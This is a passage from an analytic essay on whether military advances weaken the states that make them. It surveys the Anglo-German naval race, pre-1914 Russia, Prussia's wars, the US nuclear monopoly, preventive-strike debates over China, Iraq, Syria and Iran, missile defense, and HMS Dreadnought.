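Dunley finds no sign that the Admiralty ever studied such an attack. He argues that Fisher wanted the Germans to hear the threats and be deterred, though the evidence linking Fisher to the newspaper articles is circumstantial. The threats seem to have had some effect. In 1906 the Kaiser gave way to France in a dispute over Morocco, partly because he thought his navy and artillery unready for war. But the threats also made new trouble for Britain, because fear of a British attack encouraged the Kaiser to seek an alliance with Russia in 1905. The tsar agreed, but his government later backed out.

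Britain outbuilt Germany instead of attacking it. It laid down more ships, kept making them bigger, faster and better armed, most famously with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and raised taxes to help pay for them. Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online) counts 45 modern British battleships and battle cruisers in 1914, including those under construction, against Germany's 26. On that count, Germany was only four ships short of two thirds of the British total. Yet it had not gained the leverage Tirpitz expected, because Britain had shown that it would pay whatever it took to stay ahead.

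### Did the fleet create the Triple Entente?

Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. France and Russia were already allies, and the three powers became known as the *Triple Entente*. According to an older account, Germany's fleet drove Britain to align with them. Rose's *Between Empire and Continent* quotes the German historian Klaus Hildebrand, who had no doubt that the fleet forced Britain to do so.

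Some British officials did think in these terms. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on Germany in January 1907, part of which appears as Crowe (1907), *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*. He argued that Britain's navy had not united the world against it because Britain had protected the independence of weaker states and kept its markets open, so other countries preferred Britain to any rival as ruler of the sea. He did not expect them to be so patient with Germany, because if one state had both the greatest army and the greatest navy, the rest of the world would have to combine to get rid of the threat.

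Crowe could not tell whether Germany was planning to dominate Europe or had no clear plan at all. He thought Britain did not need to know, because a Germany that drifted into such a position would be just as dangerous as one that had aimed for it. Even sincere German assurances of peace could do little to counter this reasoning. But Crowe did not want to stop the German fleet, because he expected any attempt to dictate its size to make Germany more determined. He thought Britain would do better to lay down two ships for every German one until the Germans saw that the race was hopeless.

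Several historians argue that Britain made its agreements with France and Russia mainly to protect its empire, rather than out of fear of Germany. Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson, whose work Rose discusses, point to the Russian threat to the northwestern frontier of India. Niall Ferguson and John Charmley also put the empire first. Crowe's memorandum gives this view some support, because he describes the French agreement as a settlement of serious existing disputes and the talks with Russia in similar terms. Crowe was one of Germany's harshest critics in the Foreign Office, so he had little reason to play down an anti-German purpose. Rose thinks that British leaders saw the dangers in Europe and in the empire as connected, and that historians have paid too little attention to party politics and the press.

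Naval historians have a similar dispute. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert argue that the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia than about Germany in the first years of the twentieth century. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* challenges this view using British intelligence reports. Naval attachés wrote that Russian shipyards were slow, that the Black Sea Fleet stayed in port for eight months of the year, and that French building plans changed with each new minister. In 1900 the director of naval intelligence concluded that the Russian navy could not withstand a long struggle at sea. The Admiralty was so confident of beating these fleets that it was free to think about Germany. This does not settle the diplomatic question, because a Russian army could threaten India by land.

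The dates are also evidence against the simplest version of the older account. In Bönker's view, Germany became a primary concern in British naval policy only after the German navy laws of 1906 and 1908, and after Japan had destroyed Russian sea power in 1904–05. Britain's agreement with France came earlier, so the German fleet probably does more to explain why Britain stayed close to France and Russia than why it first approached them. Either way, Germany paid for an enormous fleet that made Britain more hostile and did not make Germany safe from Britain.

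### Russia's recovery and the war of 1914

After losing to Japan, Russia rebuilt its army, and in 1914 it adopted a program to make the army much larger by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways toward its western border. The railways worried German planners as much as the extra soldiers did. If war came, Germany intended to send most of its army against France, win in about six weeks, and then turn east. The plan would work only if Russia needed longer than that to assemble its forces, and each new railway line shortened the time Russia needed.

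To the German army's leaders, war therefore looked more winnable now than it would in 1917. At a meeting with the Kaiser on December 8, 1912, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that war was inevitable and that the sooner it came, the better. Tirpitz resisted. Michael H. Clemmesen notes that he pointed to the navy's unfinished work on a base at Heligoland and on the Kiel Canal, which would let its largest ships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. Waiting improved the navy's prospects but worsened the army's. The enlarged canal opened in the summer of 1914. That spring, according to the foreign secretary's later recollection, Moltke had urged a preventive war before Russia finished arming.

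In essays from the 1980s in the Belfer Center collection, the political scientists Van Evera and Jack Snyder argue that a *cult of the offensive*, an exaggerated faith in attack among Europe's leaders before the war, made this fear much worse. Those leaders underestimated the defense, and machine guns, barbed wire and trenches would inflict terrible losses on attackers. Van Evera argues that a strong defense weakens the case for preventive war. If German leaders had recognized its strength, they might have decided that they could hold their eastern border in 1917 even against a larger Russian army.

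Scott Sagan, whose reply is in the same collection, thinks this account confuses cause and effect. In his view, governments needed offensive plans because they had allies to protect. France had to be able to attack Germany to help Russia, and Russia had to be able to attack to help Serbia. If France had prepared only to defend itself, Germany could have beaten Russia first and then turned its full strength on France. Sagan also thinks the German plan was reasonable and came close to working. He argues that an early and believable British threat to join the war might have kept the peace.

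Other scholars doubt that Germany acted mainly out of fear. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to expand. Lieber has also argued that they were seeking dominance, and that they did not expect a short, easy war. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility for the war among several governments, so any one government's fear of another's army explains less of why it began.

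Moltke's fear of Russia is well documented, but the government had not started a war when he called for one in 1912, so something else must have changed by July 1914. The assassination of the Austrian heir gave Austria-Hungary a reason to attack Serbia, and German leaders thought they could not let their only reliable ally decline further. Bönker adds that losing the naval race had deepened their panic about Germany's future as a world power and made them more willing to take risks. If so, Germany's failure to gain a naval edge strengthened its motive to stop Russia from gaining a military one.

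Russia ended up weaker. War began three years before the program was due to finish, and the monarchy fell in 1917. If the preventive reading is right, this is the clearest of the four cases in which an advance harmed the state making it. Russia may still have been right to arm. Without the program, it would have remained at a disadvantage against a German army that had its own reasons to fight, so it would not have been very secure anyway.

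### Why no great power came to Austria's or France's rescue

Prussia is the exception. In 1866 it defeated Austria in seven weeks. Its infantry carried the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that a soldier could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader. Prussia could move troops to the war zone on five railway lines, while Austria had only one. The Prussian general staff had planned in detail how to use them. In 1870 the French had the better rifle, but Prussia and its German allies had better artillery and assembled their armies faster. They captured the French emperor within seven weeks of France's declaration of war.

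Prussia did have opponents. As Crowe recalls, its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, had bullied the smaller German states, hoping they would follow Prussia for the sake of peace. When war came in 1866, nearly all of them sided with Austria, but they were weak, and no other great power joined them. No great power helped France in 1870 either.

One reason is that few people had understood what Prussia could do. It had adopted the needle gun in the 1840s, but many foreign officers thought such a rifle would only waste ammunition. Its railways were no secret either, but nobody could tell from a map how well the staff would use them. Prussia's advantage became clear only at the decisive battle, at Königgrätz on July 3, 1866, when it was too late for Austria. The second of the argument's five premises failed here because rivals did not see the danger coming.

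The wars were also over, or nearly so, before other governments could agree on a response. After Königgrätz, some of Napoleon III's ministers wanted to send troops to the Rhine, but he settled for mediating, and the fighting stopped before the end of the month. France fought on for months after its emperor's capture in 1870, but by then any new ally would have been joining the losing side.

Bismarck's diplomacy mattered at least as much, and helps explain why Van Evera gives diplomatic conditions more weight than military ones in this period. Italy fought alongside Prussia in 1866. Russia resented Austria for failing to support it in the Crimean War, and in 1870 it used the fighting in France to end limits on its Black Sea navy. Britain had a small army and worried about French designs on Belgium, which Bismarck publicized. France declared war in 1870, so it looked like the aggressor. In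 Walt's balance-of-threat terms, several states with reason to fear Prussia thought another state was more dangerous.

Bismarck also took no Austrian land for Prussia in 1866, although he annexed Hanover and several smaller territories. Austria stayed neutral when Prussia fought France four years later. He was less careful with France in 1871, when the new German Empire annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. This gave France a lasting grievance, and Bismarck spent the rest of his career trying to prevent a hostile coalition. According to Van Evera, the network of defensive alliances he built between 1879 and 1887 helped keep the peace. France and Russia became allies only after he fell from power in 1890.

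The victories may also have hurt Germany's reputation long after its rivals had copied its methods. In his 1907 memorandum, Crowe listed the annexations of 1864, 1866 and 1871 as steps in a deliberate policy of expanding Prussia by force, and treated them as a reason to suspect Germany's plans overseas. This history made Germany's fleet look worse to Britain, which might have tolerated the same fleet from a state with a more peaceful past.

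### How much can four cases prove?

Whether a state ended up weaker depends partly on when one looks.

| Holder and starting date | About ten years later | Later still |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 479 BCE | Secure, and leading a large naval alliance | Lost its empire and most of its fleet in 404 BCE |
| Germany, 1898 | In a naval race that Britain was determined to win | Gave up most of its fleet after losing the First World War |
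| Russia, 1914 | Monarchy gone and much western territory lost | Regained most of that territory in the 1940s, as the Soviet Union |
| Prussia, 1866 | Leading a united Germany | Facing France, Russia and Britain by 1907 |

The longer the interval between a military advance and its apparent result, the more other events could explain that result. Athens also lost a great army in Sicily, and Kaiser Wilhelm II quarreled with neighbors whom Bismarck would have kept apart. Any judgment about the effect of the Athenian wall or the German fleet therefore rests on a guess about what would have happened without it.

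These cases also cannot show how often an advance provokes a dangerous reaction. They are famous because they were followed by great wars or left good records. Historians are much less likely to study an improvement in fortifications or supply that alarmed nobody. A different choice of four cases could give a more reassuring picture. Van Evera chose Europe and the United States for his tests partly because both are well recorded, but he at least compared many periods within each.

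One case is enough to disprove a claim about all advances. Prussia shows that a decisive military edge need not unite the other great powers in time to stop it, and Athens shows that building a wall can alarm the neighbors. German records also show that leaders think about periods of danger and closing opportunities. Tirpitz and Moltke both planned around them, though Tirpitz wanted to wait and Moltke wanted to fight.

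None of the four advances could have disarmed every rival. Britain could outbuild the German fleet, and France raised new armies in 1870 after losing most of its old ones. Governments that let a rival get ahead could therefore hope to recover later. Waiting would be far more dangerous if the rival's weapon destroyed their means of recovery, so governments may be more determined to stop such a weapon than they were in these cases.

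## What happened after the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for the argument that a technological advance can weaken the state that makes it. The bomb came closer than any earlier weapon to destroying a rival's means of recovery, and only the United States had it from August 1945 to August 1949. If states join forces against a rival that may soon be able to disarm them, they should have done so during those years. Yet nobody attacked the United States, and by 1949 eleven other countries had joined it in NATO.

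### Why no coalition formed against the only nuclear power

Part of the answer is that the window of vulnerability closed before most governments knew about it. The United States built the bomb in secret during the Second World War. Germany and Japan were already fighting the United States as hard as they could. The Soviet Union knew of the project from its spies, but it was an American ally that relied on American supplies. The bomb was finished by the time the Soviet Union had reason to fear it.

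A Soviet attack after the war would have made little sense. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people and could do hardly any damage to American territory. It could have invaded Western Europe, but that would have started the war in which it had the most to fear from the bomb.

The bomb was also less powerful than its reputation suggested. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In 1948 a crew needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. According to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, a 1945 study for the Army Air Forces found that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs. By the time the United States had that many, its planners had raised their estimate. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial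 capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing.

Until the long-range B-36 became fully operational in 1951, American bombers could not reach Moscow from home and needed airfields in Britain or farther east. Using the bomb against Moscow therefore required the help of allies, which gave them some say in how the United States behaved.

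Conventional forces also helped protect the Soviet Union. Western planners thought that the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe within weeks. If they were right, the Soviet Union could have responded to an American attack by invading Western Europe, even without a bomb of its own. The United States therefore could not disarm its main rival in these years, so the first of the five premises was false.

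The weakness of the American nuclear monopoly explains why the Soviet Union could risk waiting, but not why so many other states sided with the United States. If they had tolerated the monopoly only because it was weak, they should have grown warier as it became stronger. Instead, Western European governments were asking for a firmer American commitment to defend them as the stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, to about 170 bombs.

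Fear of Moscow explains this better, as Walt's balance-of-threat theory implies. The Soviet Union had an army in the middle of Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and began blockading the western sectors of Berlin that June. Even communist Yugoslavia, which broke with Stalin in 1948, soon accepted American aid.

American restraint probably mattered as well. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, a sign that it was not preparing to conquer anyone. It is hard to say how much this reassured Europeans, because fear of Moscow also pushed them toward the United States throughout the period. The cuts did not reassure Stalin, who avoided shooting at the aircraft that supplied Berlin and put enormous resources into getting a bomb.

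### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

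The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first sign a ban and destroy their bombs within three months, then discuss how to enforce it. At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

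Each side proposed a plan in which the other would take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and halt its own program while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Under either plan, American scientists would have kept their lead in knowing how to make a bomb.

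International ownership would not have solved the commitment problem either, because a government at war could seize any plant on its own soil, whoever owned it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Baruch drew on, proposed spreading the plants among countries so that a state that seized its own would not be far ahead. That might have worked once other countries had plants, but in 1946 they were all in the United States.

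Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945 and had little reason to stop it in exchange for a promise. But Baruch gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse by insisting on removing the veto, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

### Calls to attack first

The motive for preventive war was strong in these years, mainly on the American side. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear plants of any country that was not a firm ally before they became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. As in Bas and Coe's model, the state with the nuclear monopoly had a reason to fight before losing it.

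Truman's government never came close to doing so. It had too few bombs to win quickly and would probably have lost Western Europe in the meantime. It also had little idea how urgent the matter was. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, and in 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union first tested one on August 29, 1949. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on the American design, and according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, American scientists had also published a full account of their methods.

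Some of the loudest calls for preventive war came after that test, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs and would soon have many. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

The monopoly therefore does not refute the whole argument. The Soviet Union reacted by arming as fast as it could, and within four years the United States faced a new danger to its cities. But the Soviet Union would probably have wanted a bomb eventually anyway, and another country might have built one first if the United States had not.

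### China, 1963 to 1969

The next serious talk of a preventive attack concerned China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that President Kennedy's government did more than talk about an attack. Kennedy's arms control director recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting on June 21, 1963. Seaborg mentions an "accidental drop", a phrase missing from the government's published record.

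In April 1963 the American military chiefs gave their civilian superiors a list of ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes, and a nuclear strike on a selected target. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, was not a cautious man, but in his covering note he called open military force unrealistic. He wrote that China would probably retaliate if the United States acted alone, but might give in quickly if the Soviet Union helped or at least approved.

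In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because those who lacked them shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson add that, despite his quarrels with China, Khrushchev could hardly discuss attacking another communist state without damaging his standing in the communist world.

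Kennedy's officials then turned to Taiwan. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos to the nuclear sites in American aircraft. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly so far inland without being shot down. The military chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing that December, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

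Poor intelligence would have made any attack a gamble. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and suspected that Baotou, in northern China, had a reactor to make it. The Baotou site actually processed uranium. When China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, the Americans were surprised that it used enriched uranium, which came from Lanzhou.

At a meeting on September 15, President Johnson and his advisers had tentatively rejected an unprovoked strike by the United States alone but agreed to explore joint action with Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. The Soviet Union again did not respond. The president had an election to win and did not want a war with China. A State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, had also concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in East Asia.

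The analyst was largely right. The bomb did not lead China to launch a wave of attacks on its neighbors, and Burr and Richelson think a raid would have done far more harm than good. The fear that other states would side with China also proved exaggerated, although leaders in India and Japan considered building their own bombs.

Five years later, the Soviet Union was making the threats. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that China meant to discourage a Soviet attack, but that Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression and began hinting at a nuclear strike on China's nuclear plants. Chinese leaders took the hints seriously only after August 27, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike.

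China soon agreed to talks about the border, so the threats worked, but they also nearly backfired. Mao and others feared the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and left Beijing in mid-October. On October 18 China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert for the only time in its history.

Nobody knows how serious the Soviet threat to China was. Burr (2001) collected American documents in which officials wonder whether an attack is coming, and FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* describes intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering one. In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a secret American nuclear alert. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote afterward that he did not know its purpose, but it may have been a signal to Moscow to leave China alone. If so, a third power was protecting the weaker side, much as Levy and Copeland would expect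 when there are more than two great powers.

### Iraq and Syria

Before its attacks on Iran, Israel had bombed two unfinished reactors in other countries. On June 7, 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iran had bombed with little effect the year before. On September 6, 2007, they destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel lost no aircraft in either raid, and neither Iraq nor Syria struck back.

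After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq gave up on the reactor, which it had built openly, and started a much larger secret program to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had only been drifting toward a weapons program before the raid, and that the raid made Saddam Hussein commit to one. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that it might have had one if the reactor had survived. Iraq might have been close to a bomb within a few years if the Gulf War had not led to inspections that dismantled the program.

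Syria is not known to have tried again. It had depended on foreign help for a single site, and from 2011 its government was fighting a civil war. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, so Syria could deny that it had lost a reactor, which spared its president some of the pressure to retaliate.

Two cases are too few to be sure, but a raid seems to delay a program longest when the target can't easily rebuild. Iraq had the money and the engineers to rebuild.

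### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran is a much larger test. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports that this was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found no credible sign of an organized weapons program but considered the stockpile a serious concern.

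Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, starting a war that has continued at a lower intensity since the spring. *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, goes through each step of making a weapon. The table combines its findings with those of The Korea Times.

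| Part of the program | Effect of the strikes | What Iran may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Processing uranium ore | Probably destroyed the only plant | Existing stocks of processed ore |
| Turning it into gas for enrichment | Destroyed the only known plant | The ability to build a secret one |
| Enrichment | Destroyed or badly damaged three plants and probably many of about 18,000 running centrifuges | Nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not running, and a new plant at Isfahan |
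| Uranium enriched to 60% | Buried much of it at Isfahan | Slightly more than 200 kg there, and some at Natanz |
| Making uranium metal | Destroyed the main facility | Laboratories elsewhere |
| Scientists | Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 | Many others with training |

The strikes clearly set Iran's nuclear program back. As of October 2026, not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium. But the uranium Iran had already enriched matters most, because a few centrifuges could bring it to weapons grade fairly quickly. American intelligence agencies say they watch the Isfahan site and are confident they would notice any attempt to dig the uranium out.

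Outsiders know much less about the rest than before. The IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then, Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. According to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, and declared that agreement over in November. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September 2026.

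The enrichment plant at Isfahan is a particular worry because inspectors have never seen it and it seems to be in tunnels that American bombs largely missed. Iran told the IAEA about the plant the day before the first Israeli attack. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

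Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. Even if this explanation is self-serving, it points to a problem for Debs and Monteiro's argument that transparency brings peace. Inspections that find something alarming not only fail to reassure a rival but also show it what to bomb.

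The attacks may have made Iran more interested in having a bomb. Its leader, Ali Khamenei, had declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam, and he died in the first days of the 2026 war. Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor* notes that his son and successor, Mojtaba, has not said publicly whether the ban still holds. In November 2026 the clerics who choose the leader said that reviewing Iran's military doctrine and its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). But Iran had not left the treaty, and its top security official said it had not decided to change its nuclear doctrine.

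Diplomacy has not settled the nuclear dispute between the United States and Iran. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the two countries reached a preliminary deal in June 2026, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The deal collapsed within weeks. Iran wants guarantees against another attack, which are hard to give. The United States had already withdrawn from one nuclear agreement in 2018.

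The war has also hurt the attackers far more than the raids on Iraq and Syria did. Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised energy prices around the world. Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war* says voter anger over the war and fuel prices contributed to the Republicans' loss of both houses of Congress in November. Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026) reports that Qatar's prime minister said in early December that mediation sometimes reached a stalemate.

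For Iran itself, the long years spent close to a bomb, in the window of vulnerability, have been a disaster so far. North Korea passed through the window faster. It has had nuclear weapons since 2006, and nobody has bombed its program. Iranians who want a bomb can point to that contrast, though North Korea also had thousands of artillery guns within range of Seoul, which helped dissuade the United States from bombing its reactor in 1994.

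### Why the strong attack the weak

In almost all of these cases, the state that attacked or thought about attacking was stronger than its target. It usually had nuclear weapons already, as Israel almost certainly does, and wanted to keep the other state from getting them. The coalitions were also aimed at weaker states. Kennedy wanted the two superpowers to act together against a poor country with no bomb, and the United States joined Israel against Iran.

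This is the reverse of the five-premise argument, in which weaker states unite against a leader. The cases do support two of the argument's five premises. States notice others' weapons programs, and they do not trust promises about how the weapons will be used. But who gets attacked depends mostly on how much the attacker stands to lose, which is least when the target is weak.

Another advantage for the leading state is that its existing weapons protect it while it develops the next one. When the United States decided in 1950 to build a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union could not have bombed the laboratories without expecting atomic bombs in return. A rival would attack only if it believed that facing the new weapon would be worse than fighting a nuclear war now, and no government seems to have believed that so far.

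That record is only partly reassuring, because no leading state since 1945 has been visibly close to a weapon that could disarm every rival. A shield against attack may be the closest thing to such a weapon.

### When a shield helps the attacker

In 1967, American leaders tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defenses could make a first strike more attractive, even though shooting down incoming missiles hurts nobody. Kosygin told them that defense was moral and offense was not.

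An invented example shows why. Two states, A and B, have 1,000 warheads each, and A builds 150 interceptors that each have an 80% chance of stopping a warhead. If B strikes first with all its warheads, A stops about 120 and 880 get through. If A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's force, B has only 100 warheads left. A can then fire two interceptors at each of 50 warheads and one at each of the other 50, and about 12 get through. The interceptors therefore give A little protection unless it attacks first.

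B can respond by building more warheads. To be sure of landing 100 after a first strike that destroys 90% of its force, it now needs 2,200 instead of 1,000. So 150 interceptors could lead B to build 1,200 more warheads, which A would then want to match. B could also make its existing force harder to destroy. If 22% of its warheads survived a first strike instead of 10%, it would not need any new ones.

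By 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted this reasoning. The *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* of that year allowed each superpower two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Neither could defend its whole territory. Each side in effect agreed to leave its people exposed so that the other would not fear a first strike. The treaty was easier to accept because missiles with several warheads had already made a full defense look hopeless.

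China complicated the US-Soviet bargain from the start. Burr and Richelson note that American officials in the 1960s justified missile defense by citing the missiles China was expected to have in the 1970s. A limited defense might have stopped a Chinese attack, even though it could not have stopped a Soviet one.

**The Strategic Defense Initiative.** In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research program to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", partly with weapons in space. He admitted in the same speech that defenses combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied within days that the plan would disarm the Soviet Union by taking away its ability to retaliate. At a summit in Iceland in 1986, Reagan offered to share the technology with Andropov's successor, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev did not believe him and pointed out that the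 United States would not even share dairy equipment. They came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the program to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

No part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program, was close to working. Gorbachev was reacting to what it might become, which suggests that a shield can alarm a rival long before it works. Soviet scientists told him that decoys and other countermeasures would be much cheaper than a matching shield. In 1987 he stopped making limits on the program a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has studied Soviet records, doubts that the program did much to speed up the end of the Cold War.

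The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea and Iran. It now has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Russia has well over a thousand deployed warheads, so the interceptors could not stop a full Russian attack. Even so, in 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to American defenses, including a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Russia announced successful tests of the missile and the drone in October 2025.

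China had more to worry about, since it had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States when the treaty ended. It has since built hundreds of missile silos and now has more than 600 warheads. American defenses are probably one of several reasons for this buildup. China may also want a larger arsenal in case of a war over Taiwan, or because it fears that accurate American weapons could destroy its missiles on the ground.

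In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a far larger missile defense system, later named Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Earlier American plans focused on small nuclear powers, but this one is meant to stop attacks by Russia and China too. That May the two countries jointly called it deeply destabilizing. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired without a successor.

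Russia and China have responded to American missile defenses by building more weapons, including more unusual ones, rather than by attacking or forming a formal alliance. The United States may therefore face larger arsenals than it would have without these defenses, and its few dozen interceptors protect it only against a small attack.

### Does it matter who holds the technology?

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that this kind of analysis treats states as interchangeable and leaves out the most important factor, which is what each state wants. In his view, the United States and its allies are broadly content with the international order, so new technology in their hands should help to keep the peace. He sees Russia and China as wanting to change that order, so a new advantage might tempt them to seize territory from a neighbor. The United States might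 then come to the neighbor's aid, and the war could turn nuclear.

Kroenig also doubts that a state would launch its weapons for fear of losing them. A state in a crisis has other choices, all of them better than starting a nuclear war. The events of 1969 support his view, since Chinese leaders who expected a surprise attack left the capital, put their forces on alert and kept negotiating. Kroenig adds that wars are more common between states of equal strength, so a clear American lead may be safer than parity.

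The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence for part of this. Most of Western Europe would surely have reacted differently if Stalin had been the only leader with the bomb. Kroenig's figures on later crises also support it, since the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents.

But Kroenig's argument is mainly about how the state with the advantage will behave, and its rivals act on their fears. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. Officials in Moscow and Beijing, however, have to plan for future American presidents, and they have watched the United States bomb Iran twice. Those attacks don't contradict Kroenig, who allowed for force against countries like Iran, but they are unlikely to reassure a rival.

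He also writes that greater power can make states more ambitious. If so, a state that is content now may want more once it is far ahead. He advises keeping new military technology from Russia and China while the democracies extend their lead. That might deter an attack on Taiwan or Eastern Europe, but it also gives Russia and China a motive for preventive attack.

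## How can an advance weaken its holder when nobody attacks?

An advance can weaken its holder even if no rival attacks the holder or joins a coalition against it. The advance may make the holder's older weapons obsolete, or rivals may copy it and benefit more than the holder does. The holder may also come to rely on equipment that an enemy could disable.

Whether the holder made a mistake depends on whether a rival would have made the advance if the holder had held back. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state's security stands at 70 out of 100. If it builds a new weapon and rivals copy it, its security falls to 55. If it holds back and a rival builds the weapon first, its security falls to 40. The state is safest if nobody builds the weapon, but in this example building is the better choice if the chance of a rival going ahead is above 50%.

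### HMS Dreadnought

At the start of the twentieth century, a typical battleship had four 12-inch guns, various smaller ones, and piston engines that drove it at 15 to 18 knots. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight to one side. Having one main size of gun made aiming simpler. The ship's steam turbines, the first in any battleship, let it sustain almost 21 knots. According to 1914-1918-online, *Dreadnought* made all other battleships obsolete.

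Britain owned more of those battleships than anyone else. The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* puts Britain's lead over foreign navies at 25 first-class battleships before the new ship, and at one ship in the newest class afterward. The comparison overstates the loss, because older battleships could still fight one another, bombard coasts and escort convoys. But they were unlikely to survive long against the new type in a major battle.

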